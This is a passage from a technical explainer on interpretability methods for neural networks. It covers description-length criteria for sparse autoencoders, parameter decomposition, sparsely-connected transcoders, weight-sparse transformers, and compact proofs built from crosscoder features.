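Most of this code's length comes from its dictionary. Each direction has 768 numbers, or 5,376 bits at the same precision, and is used for only one token, so the total is about 5,413 bits per token. The SAE's 25,000 directions add about 0.13 bits per token, because they are shared across a billion tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the dictionary because its size doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. This is reasonable for an SAE, but a dictionary with one feature per input grows in proportion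 to the data.

### Strokes in handwritten digits

For a fairer test, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The SAEs differed in dictionary size and L0 but had about the same error on test images. The researchers rounded each strength to roughly 5 bits, which barely changed the error, and then calculated the description lengths.

With a small dictionary and many active features, the description length rose in proportion to L0, and the features were small fragments of digits. With a large dictionary and few active features, most of the bits were used to name the active features, and the features looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from an SAE between these two extremes, whose features were longer strokes that could belong to several digits.

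This is encouraging because nothing in the criterion refers to strokes. However, the SAEs were trained on images rather than a network's activations, so the experiment can't show whether the shortest description contains the features a network uses. The method also requires training and comparing many SAEs, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

### Features that make sense separately

A short code can still be hard to understand. A decoder with non-linear steps might compress the activations further, but the effect of one feature would then depend on which others were active. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement that they call independent additivity:

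e(z) ≈ Σᵢ e(zᵢ)

Here z is the whole code, zᵢ is the part that belongs to feature i, and e maps a code to its explanation. For example, the explanations "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" combine into "big blue bouncy ball". If explanations didn't combine this way, we would have to study features in pairs or larger sets.

An ordinary SAE adds its feature directions together, so it meets the requirement for the activation vector. This doesn't guarantee that verbal explanations of the features can also be added together. The pairs of dense features in Gemma-2-2B whose meanings changed from one text to another seem to be a case where they can't.

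Independent additivity also determines how to count the bits more exactly. If we treat each feature separately, the description length is the sum of the features' separate costs. A feature that is either on or off and has density p costs, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input. This quantity is called the entropy. It is 1 bit for a feature that is on half the time and 0.47 bits for one that is on a tenth of the time.

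### Splitting and hierarchies

Entropy gives a reason not to split features. Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An SAE can learn these two features, or it can learn three that never occur together: "A alone", "B alone" and "A with B". Splitting always lowers L0, in this case from 0.20 to 0.19, but it raises the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits because there is one more feature to encode. If A and B instead occur together on more than about 2.5% of inputs, splitting gives the shorter description.

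Both dictionaries encode the same information, which is which of four cases has occurred. Their description lengths differ only because we encode each feature separately, which wastes bits if the features are dependent. Minimising description length therefore selects the features that are closest to independent.

For a hierarchy, Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a different code. All birds are animals, so the sender can first report whether there is an animal and mention birds only if there is one. The cost is

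H(p_A) + p_A H(p_B|A)

where p_A is the share of inputs with an animal and p_B|A is the share of those animals that are birds. The same code works for the earlier example of absorption, in which elephants appeared on 5% of inputs and other animals on 20%.

| Features | Code | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Elephant" and "other animal" | separate | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| "Animal" and "elephant" | separate | 0.30 | 1.098 |
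| "Animal" and "elephant" | "elephant" only after "animal" | 0.30 | 0.992 |

The hierarchical code is the shortest, even though it has a higher L0 than the absorbed pair. But this is true only if the SAE is built so that "elephant" can't be active without "animal". In an ordinary SAE, which encodes the two features separately, the absorbed pair has a shorter description length as well as a lower L0.

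The four-digit numbers show a similar problem with composed features. Suppose each activation vector has 100 entries and is the sum of four directions, one for each digit, so all three dictionaries below can reconstruct it exactly. If each entry in a direction takes 7 bits, a direction takes 700 bits.

| Dictionary | Bits per input | Bits for the dictionary | Shortest of the three for |
|---|---|---|---|
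| Single digits | 18.8 | 28,000 | up to 43,000 inputs |
| Two-digit blocks | 16.2 | 140,000 | 43,000 to 4.8 million inputs |
| One per number | 14.7 | 7,000,000 | more than 4.8 million inputs |

The digits in different positions are independent, but exactly one digit is active in each position. Encoding the 40 features separately doesn't use this constraint, so merging features saves some bits. With enough data, the saving exceeds the bits needed to describe the larger dictionary, and one feature per number gives the shortest total description. A decomposition with one feature per input therefore has a long description when inputs rarely repeat, as with long passages of text, but not when a small set of inputs occurs repeatedly.

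### Ties between explanations

One of the proposal's authors has also argued that accuracy and L0 together don't always determine a best explanation. Suppose a dictionary contains directions f₁, f₂ and f₃, where f₃ = f₂ − αf₁ for some number α. Then

f₁ + f₂ = (1 + α)f₁ + f₃

Both sides give the same activation vector with two active features, so they tie on both criteria. If f₂ and f₃ have different labels, the vector has two different explanations. We could choose the one the SAE's encoder produces, but another encoder trained for the same dictionary could produce the other.

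Description length can break the tie, because unusual strengths take more bits to send. If α is 3 and f₁ usually has a strength near 1, the left side takes fewer bits, since the right side gives f₁ a strength of 4. An L1 penalty would make the same choice here, because its total is 2 for the left side and 5 for the right. The argument for description length is that it has an independent justification, whereas it is hard to say why L1 should break ties rather than some other measure of size.

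A quick search of the Gemma Scope SAEs found three features that approximately fit this pattern. One pair had labels only about symbols, while the other pair's labels also covered expressions of inability. But α was only 0.01, so f₂ and f₃ pointed in almost the same direction. Their different labels may therefore be better evidence about unreliable labelling than about the choice of criteria.

Choosing an SAE by description length still requires balancing two criteria, description length and accuracy. One SAE might have the shorter description when we allow a large error, and another when we allow only a small one. When a reader raised this possibility, the researchers said they expected something like it, at least when every feature has the same precision, but hadn't tested it. If so, the best SAE depends on how much error we choose to allow.

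### Dictionaries with different errors

The criterion is also limited to comparing SAEs that are equally accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that it therefore can't find the right L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because changing L0 also changes the error.

Fel and colleagues' version avoids this by including the cost of correcting the error. They add up four parts:

- the bits to name the active blocks
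- the bits for the coefficients inside those blocks
- the bits to describe what the reconstruction leaves out, down to a chosen level of detail
- the bits for the dictionary, divided by the number of activation vectors that share it

A decomposition may reconstruct the activations poorly, but its errors add to the description length. To choose the level of detail, DINOv3's activations were rounded more and more coarsely until the model got worse at three tasks. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered as long as the rounded activations kept about 80% of the variance, while depth estimation needed about 90%. These results give a reason for choosing a particular level of detail, although the right level still depends on the task.

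Most of the saving from blocks comes from using fewer bits to identify what is active. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes 164 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same number of directions needs 497 bits to identify 48 active ones out of 24,576. Fel and colleagues warn that description length changes little near its minimum, so they trust the general advantage of small blocks more than any particular block size. In one of their three versions, single directions were sometimes best.

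In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove in a simplified model that a short and accurate code often won't keep concepts apart. Suppose an SAE has room for two features but the data contain three concepts, A, B and C, at right angles and with equal strength. Merging A and B into one feature gives a lower error than leaving out either of them if each occurs with the other more often than without it. Even uncorrelated concepts meet this condition if each is present on 60% of inputs.

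Mencattini and colleagues measure the length of a code by L0 rather than in bits, so their result doesn't directly refute the description length criterion. But both dictionaries in this example have two features, and counting bits gives no obvious reason to prefer the one that keeps the concepts separate. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that an SAE's mixed features are often an optimal response to the data rather than a failure of training.

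### Short codes and the network's computation

The most serious objection is that a short description of the activations need not match how the network computes. In the modular addition networks, for example, an SAE needs 16 directions to represent four circles, and eight of them are usually active. At 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 8 × (7 + 4) = 88 bits for each number. With one feature per number, it gives 7 + log₂ 113, or about 14 bits. The shorter code hides the rule for addition, and its length doesn't include the lookup table that the next step would then need.

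Like L0, description length can't distinguish two networks that have the same activation vectors but use them differently. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats conciseness as one of several virtues of an explanation, so faithfulness can be tested separately.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues make the objection explicitly in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). Their co-author Lee Sharkey helped write the original proposal. They agree that interpretability needs short descriptions, but argue that we want to describe the computation, meaning the non-linear steps that turn inputs into outputs. Their own method instead looks for a short description of the parameters (the network's learned weights) that matter on each input, as *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) had proposed. They call this a proxy too, and say that the field has no general measure of how simple a piece of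 computation is.

A decomposition of parameters rather than activations can also have one component per input. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one with a separate set of weights for every training example, each chosen to give the network's exact output on that example. Only one set is needed at a time, and we could construct them all without looking inside the network.

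## Looking for sparsity in the computation instead of the activations

Lucius Bushnaq favours decomposing parameters partly because a network's circuits may not all use the same features. A circuit is a part of a network that does one job, such as recalling a fact. A dictionary gives one list of features for a layer, and Bushnaq has described a simple model in which no single list suits every circuit.

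### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace of its activation space. The subspace is spanned by 50 attribute directions, such as size, furriness and tail length, and each animal's direction is a weighted sum of them. Some circuits read the animal directions, for example to recall facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, for example to predict that a furry animal will bother people with allergies.

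If we describe the activations with a dictionary of animals, the circuit for facts about elephants has one connection, to "elephant", but a circuit that reads size has up to 1,000, because nearly every animal contributes to size. With a dictionary of attributes, the size circuit has one connection and the elephant circuit has 50. When one animal is present, L0 is 1 with the animal dictionary and about 50 with the attribute dictionary, so a method that optimizes for sparse activations would learn the animal dictionary and leave the attribute circuits hard to follow.

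Combining the animal and attribute features in one dictionary fails because either kind alone can already account for the whole activation vector. For example, let size be the direction (1, 0), tail length (0, 1) and elephant (0.8, 0.6). On text about an elephant, the activation vector is (0.8, 0.6), which equals both 1 × elephant and 0.8 × size + 0.6 × tail length. Adding these two descriptions gives (1.6, 1.2), twice the right vector.

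Halving all the coefficients corrects the sum, but it doesn't fix the circuits. The features then have strengths of 0.5 for elephant, 0.4 for size and 0.3 for tail length. A neuron that reads the elephant direction still gets a total of 1, with 0.5 from "elephant", 0.32 from "size" and 0.18 from "tail length". In the full example, the elephant circuit would have 51 connections and the size circuit 1,001, so each would be harder to follow than in the dictionary that suits it. The coefficients would also no longer equal the values that the circuits use.

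The commenter chanind objected that this model has no separate notion of an elephant. If an elephant is only the sum of its attributes, the model can't tell it from a rabbit with the same attributes. It also can't represent an elephant with arbitrary attributes, such as one that is tiny, pink and furry with no trunk. On this view the attributes are the real units, and "elephant" is a composed feature like "red square". Another commenter imagined training the model further so that it learned a new attribute, the Scrabble score of each animal's name. New circuits might include this attribute when they read "elephant", while old ones would leave it out, so the two would share no elephant feature.

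Bushnaq accepted that the model can't combine an elephant with arbitrary attributes, but said that superposition limits any model to a few active features at a time. The model can still represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction. In 50 dimensions, these would typically overlap by about 1/√50, or 0.14, which is small enough for circuits to read both. In his view, the elephant direction matters because a circuit reads it, whatever we call the real units. Describing that circuit in terms of 50 attributes, or in terms of neurons, would make it hard to recognise. In the Scrabble case, a good method should show two circuits that read slightly different directions.

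He also suggested a version in which the animals occupy 100 dimensions, 50 for attributes and 50 for labels, with each animal's label a random direction. chanind thought a dictionary of labels and attributes could describe such a model. This would work well if the elephant circuit read only the label. If it read the whole elephant direction, it would still have 51 connections. The activations are the same in both cases, so we have to look at the weights to tell which the circuit reads.

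Bushnaq guesses that such cases are common, because a language model has many circuits and there is little reason for them to share one set of features. He hasn't measured this. He suggests finding the circuits first, and then seeing which directions they read and write.

### Decomposing the weights

Splitting the weights avoids counting the elephant twice. Suppose one neuron reads the elephant direction and another reads size. Their weight matrix, with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), is the sum of two simpler matrices, one for each neuron. On an elephant, the two parts give the correct outputs, 1 and 0.8. The parts only have to sum to the original weights, so the directions they read can overlap in any way.

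In practice, a single computation may be spread over many neurons and layers, which makes the parts harder to find. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first method for finding them, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It is based on the idea that a network doesn't need all its weights for every input. If some of the weights store the fact that the sky is blue, we should be able to remove them without changing the output on inputs that don't depend on that fact.

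Each component in this method is a full set of weights for the network. The loss has three terms. The first is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. The second keeps the number of components used on each input small. To compute it, the method estimates how much each component affects the output, runs the network with only the k most influential ones, and penalises any difference from the original output. The third penalises components that span more layers or directions than necessary.

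This takes a lot of memory, because every component is as large as the network. The researcher also has to choose k, and the estimates of influence are often poor. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems by splitting each weight matrix W into much smaller pieces:

W ≈ Σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads one direction vᵢ and writes along one direction uᵢ. For every input x, a small trained network predicts the subcomponent's causal importance gᵢ(x), a number from 0 to 1. If it is 0, removing any amount of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged. To test this, training multiplies each subcomponent by

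mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ) rᵢ

where rᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays in full, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. The loss has four terms:

- the squared difference between W and the sum of the subcomponents
- the difference between the original output and the output with random strengths
- the same difference when only one layer at a time has random strengths
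- the sum of the importances, each raised to a power p, which favours using few subcomponents per input

The random strengths rule out a separate set of weights for every input. For example, a network that doubles its input has a single weight, 2. A lookup table for ten inputs could have ten components, each with weight 2 and each marked as important on one input. To make the total equal 2, it needs an eleventh component with weight −18, marked as never important. If we keep only the component for the current input, the output is always right. But if the other ten can have any strength between nothing and full, the total weight can be anything from −16 to 20. A single component with weight 2, marked as important on every input, keeps the total at 2.

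### What parameter decomposition finds

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the stochastic method on Elhage and colleagues' toy network, which compresses five features into two numbers. Its weight matrix has a column for each feature, and an input needs only the columns for its active features. The method had room for 20 subcomponents but found five, each matching one column with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and about 99% of its length. It shrank the other 15 to almost nothing. The earlier method recovered about 90% of the length.

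They then added a layer that passes the two numbers on unchanged. A transcoder could keep dividing this layer into more and narrower features. The stochastic method used two subcomponents, the fewest that can add up to the layer's weights, even though nearly every input needs both. So it can find a dense mechanism despite a penalty that favours sparsity.

The decomposition still depends on the strength of the penalty. In another toy network, 50 neurons approximate 100 functions. Bushnaq and colleagues found 100 subcomponents in the weights leading into the neurons, one for each function. In the weights leading out, they found 50 subcomponents that work together as one block, which they think is the right description. When the penalty was too strong, the block split into roughly one subcomponent per function. The outputs also became less accurate, a sign that something was wrong. The earlier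 method had split the block in a similar way, which they attribute to a poor choice of k.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues moved to a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They kept the random strengths and added an adversarial search for combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that change the output as much as possible. The subcomponents in the earlier method added up only approximately to the weights, so the new method includes a leftover part that makes the sum exact. Training keeps this part small, and the method treats it as unimportant on every input.

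The other new term penalises subcomponents that are used on many inputs. A single subcomponent can do two unrelated jobs on different inputs, and splitting it by job doesn't change the number of subcomponents used on each input. The penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important on n inputs is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). This expression equals 9,967 for one subcomponent used on 1,000 inputs, but totals 8,969 for two used on 500 each, so the penalty favours separating the jobs. It would also favour splitting a subcomponent that does a single general job, but the random and adversarial tests discourage this.

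The method had room for 38,912 subcomponents and used about 10,000, of which 205 were needed for an average token. When the researchers varied the capacity from half to four times this number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly stricter count, while the number of features in transcoders rose almost in proportion to their size. This is good evidence that the method avoids feature splitting, at least in a small model.

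Some subcomponents the method found were far from sparse. In the second layer, one was important on 96.7% of tokens and another on 99.8%. Together they direct attention to recent tokens across several attention heads. Removing the first greatly reduced this attention, while removing others of the same type had little effect.

The decomposition is still only approximate. With only the subcomponents marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. In the adversarial tests, some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents also changed the output drastically. The difference from the original predictions, on a scale where 0 means identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination and 40.2 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues think the method should be more robust than this, but they don't want it to withstand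 every attack, because an adversary can also exploit random noise in parts of the network that do almost nothing.

Compared with transcoders, the method gave more accurate predictions at the same sparsity when each method used its standard training, but this advantage disappeared when all of them were trained on the same objectives. A list of subcomponents also doesn't yet explain how they interact inside the neurons. The researchers still consider the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

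### Transcoders with few connections

Another option is to keep the dictionary and limit the connections between its features, so that most features have no connection to most others. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a note by one of the researchers who trained sparse networks at OpenAI, calls this circuit sparsity. It differs from activation sparsity, which means that each feature is rarely active. A feature can be active on one token in a million and still depend on thousands of earlier features.

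*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes an early attempt to train for both. The strength of a connection is the product of the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later feature reads. A learned mask, which is the same for every input, keeps some connections and sets the rest to zero.

During training, the dictionaries run in two ways. In the ordinary run, they take the network's own activations as input. In the sparse run, each feature receives input only through the connections that the mask keeps. The loss has a reconstruction term for each run, a term that keeps the sparse run faithful to the original model, and a penalty on the number of connections. The ordinary run is included partly because a sparse run trained alone could become a new model that reaches the same activations by different means, the problem already seen with cross-layer transcoders.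 The method doesn't explain attention patterns, which it copies from the original model.

In Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers, the error fell as the number of connections rose. Many connections made sense, such as a feature for biographies that depended on features for words like "university" and "faculty", but others didn't. Many features also stopped activating during training, which made the reconstruction worse.

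One feature, for capitalised words after "of", had 169 connections. Most led to features for "of" in different contexts, although a single "of" direction would have been enough. The researcher suggested Matryoshka SAEs as a remedy, but recognised that the problem might be fundamental, given Bushnaq's argument. If some circuits read "animal" and others read "elephant", the dictionary needs both, and then counts the same part of the activation vector twice. The results are too preliminary to show whether limiting connections works, but they show that the limit isn't enough by itself to produce the units a circuit uses.

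### Networks trained with mostly zero weights

Researchers can train a network with few connections instead of untangling an existing one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI in 2025 in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They trained the models on Python code, then tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each.

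For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well when they fixed each part outside it at its average value. They measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the non-zero weights between its parts. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the parts in the circuit severely harmed performance.

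One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One early neuron is positive on both kinds of opening mark, and a second is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The main parts of the circuit have only 41 edges in total, including edges outside the circuit, so it might have been possible to find the circuit without knowing the task.

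Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues used this to predict errors in the full model. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.04 over 50, so the model should close a long nested list as if it were flat, and it did. An extra open bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors, as the circuit implied. These tests are stronger than checking the circuit on more examples of the same kind.

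Making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They also don't expect to train a frontier model this way, because their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

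They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned to translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose a single mark. This suggests that the two models use similar information, but they may still process it differently.

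A small circuit can also be misleading. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication, again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits than ordinary ones. But its search for small circuits also found one for a nonsense task, which was to continue sentences like "when leo went to the woods" with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this correctly more than 95% of the time. The sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

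Some nodes also changed their role. One was positive on male names in the full model, but negative on female names once the rest of the network was removed. In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the researcher searched for circuits using only examples where the names had different genders. Many of the circuits chose the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. They failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those cases right.

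The replication replaced the values of removed nodes with zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Its criticism is of the search for circuits, and leaves open whether sparse weights are a good idea. In a comment, a researcher working on parameter decomposition reported similar problems and explained that removing many nodes from a large network can produce almost any result, because the search can choose removals whose effects combine to give the right answer. The researcher proposed using the adversarial test from parameter decomposition, which requires the circuit to work whichever of the other nodes remain.

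The commenter suspected, without having checked, that recent work on neurons might have the same problem. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that, for tracing circuits, a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of SAEs. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), 14 of 15 further circuits reached a faithfulness score of at least 0.95 with no more than 50 neurons, and the median was 12. These results weaken the case for learning a dictionary first, but neuron counts are open to the same doubt as edge counts until the circuits pass stricter tests.

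### Proof length as a measure of understanding

We can measure an explanation by how much work it saves, instead of by counting features or connections. To prove how accurate a network is on a set of inputs, we can run it on every one. This gives an exact answer but is the longest proof. If we understand how the network works, we can skip some of these runs. For example, 40 explanations, one for each digit in each position, can cover all 10,000 four-digit numbers. If an explanation is wrong, the proof either fails or guarantees very little.

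A proof can therefore be judged by its length and by how close its guarantee is to the true performance. Better understanding should give a closer guarantee at the same length. Under this approach, known as compact proofs, a separate explanation for each input counts as no explanation. Researchers previously had to write each proof by hand.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Jason Gross co-wrote, sets out how to build such a proof from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is useful here because it describes every layer with the same features. The proof goes through the network one layer at a time and limits how far the crosscoder's description can be from the true activations:

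error after this layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds a new error of 0.1, the limit on the total error is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, 0.7 after three and 1.5 after four. In a deep network, the new errors therefore have to be very small to keep this limit low.

Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. Working out each feature's effect separately would keep the proof short, but several features may feed into the same neuron. The proof therefore treats each neuron as if it received input only from its dominant feature, the one that contributes most. Suppose three features contribute 3, 2 and −1 to a neuron that sets negative totals to zero. The neuron's output is 4, and the simplified version gives 3. The true difference is 1, but the proof's error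 bound is 3 because it adds the sizes of the two ignored contributions.

The interaction measure uses these ignored contributions. For a feature j at neuron k, it is proportional to

‖oₖ‖ · |cⱼ (wₖ · fⱼ)|

where cⱼ and fⱼ are the feature's strength and direction, wₖ is the list of weights into the neuron, and oₖ is the list of weights out of it. A feature therefore interacts strongly if it contributes a lot to a neuron that has a large effect, but isn't that neuron's dominant feature.

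The study tested this on a small language model trained on children's stories, using a crosscoder with 1,536 features. On average, the dominant feature supplied 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Adding a penalty on the average size of all the other contributions raised this share to 60% with essentially no increase in reconstruction error. Raising it to 92% increased the error by about 25%.

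They also tested how well the model worked when each neuron in a middle layer received only its dominant feature. With the penalty, this kept 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder preserved, compared with 10% without it. Many features can be active on the same token, as long as they mostly affect different neurons, so this isn't a decomposition with one feature per input.

Written descriptions of the features predicted their activity about as well with the penalty as without it. But the penalty changes the crosscoder, not the network, so fewer interactions don't show that the network itself keeps these computations apart. When the penalty was strong enough to raise the dominant share to about 80%, the full crosscoder preserved only half as much of the middle layer's performance as it did without the penalty.

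The measure can also be used to group features by what they do together instead of by how similar their directions are. The researchers used it to sort the 1,536 features into 73 groups. Given descriptions of some features from a group, a language model picked another member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

The proof gives a useful guarantee for a single layer of neurons but not yet for the full network, where the errors are too large. The crosscoder preserved more than 90% of performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last, and the study doesn't fully treat interactions in attention. The researchers conclude that crosscoder features leave much of the computation unexplained, and that a useful proof will also need an account of the circuits that connect them.
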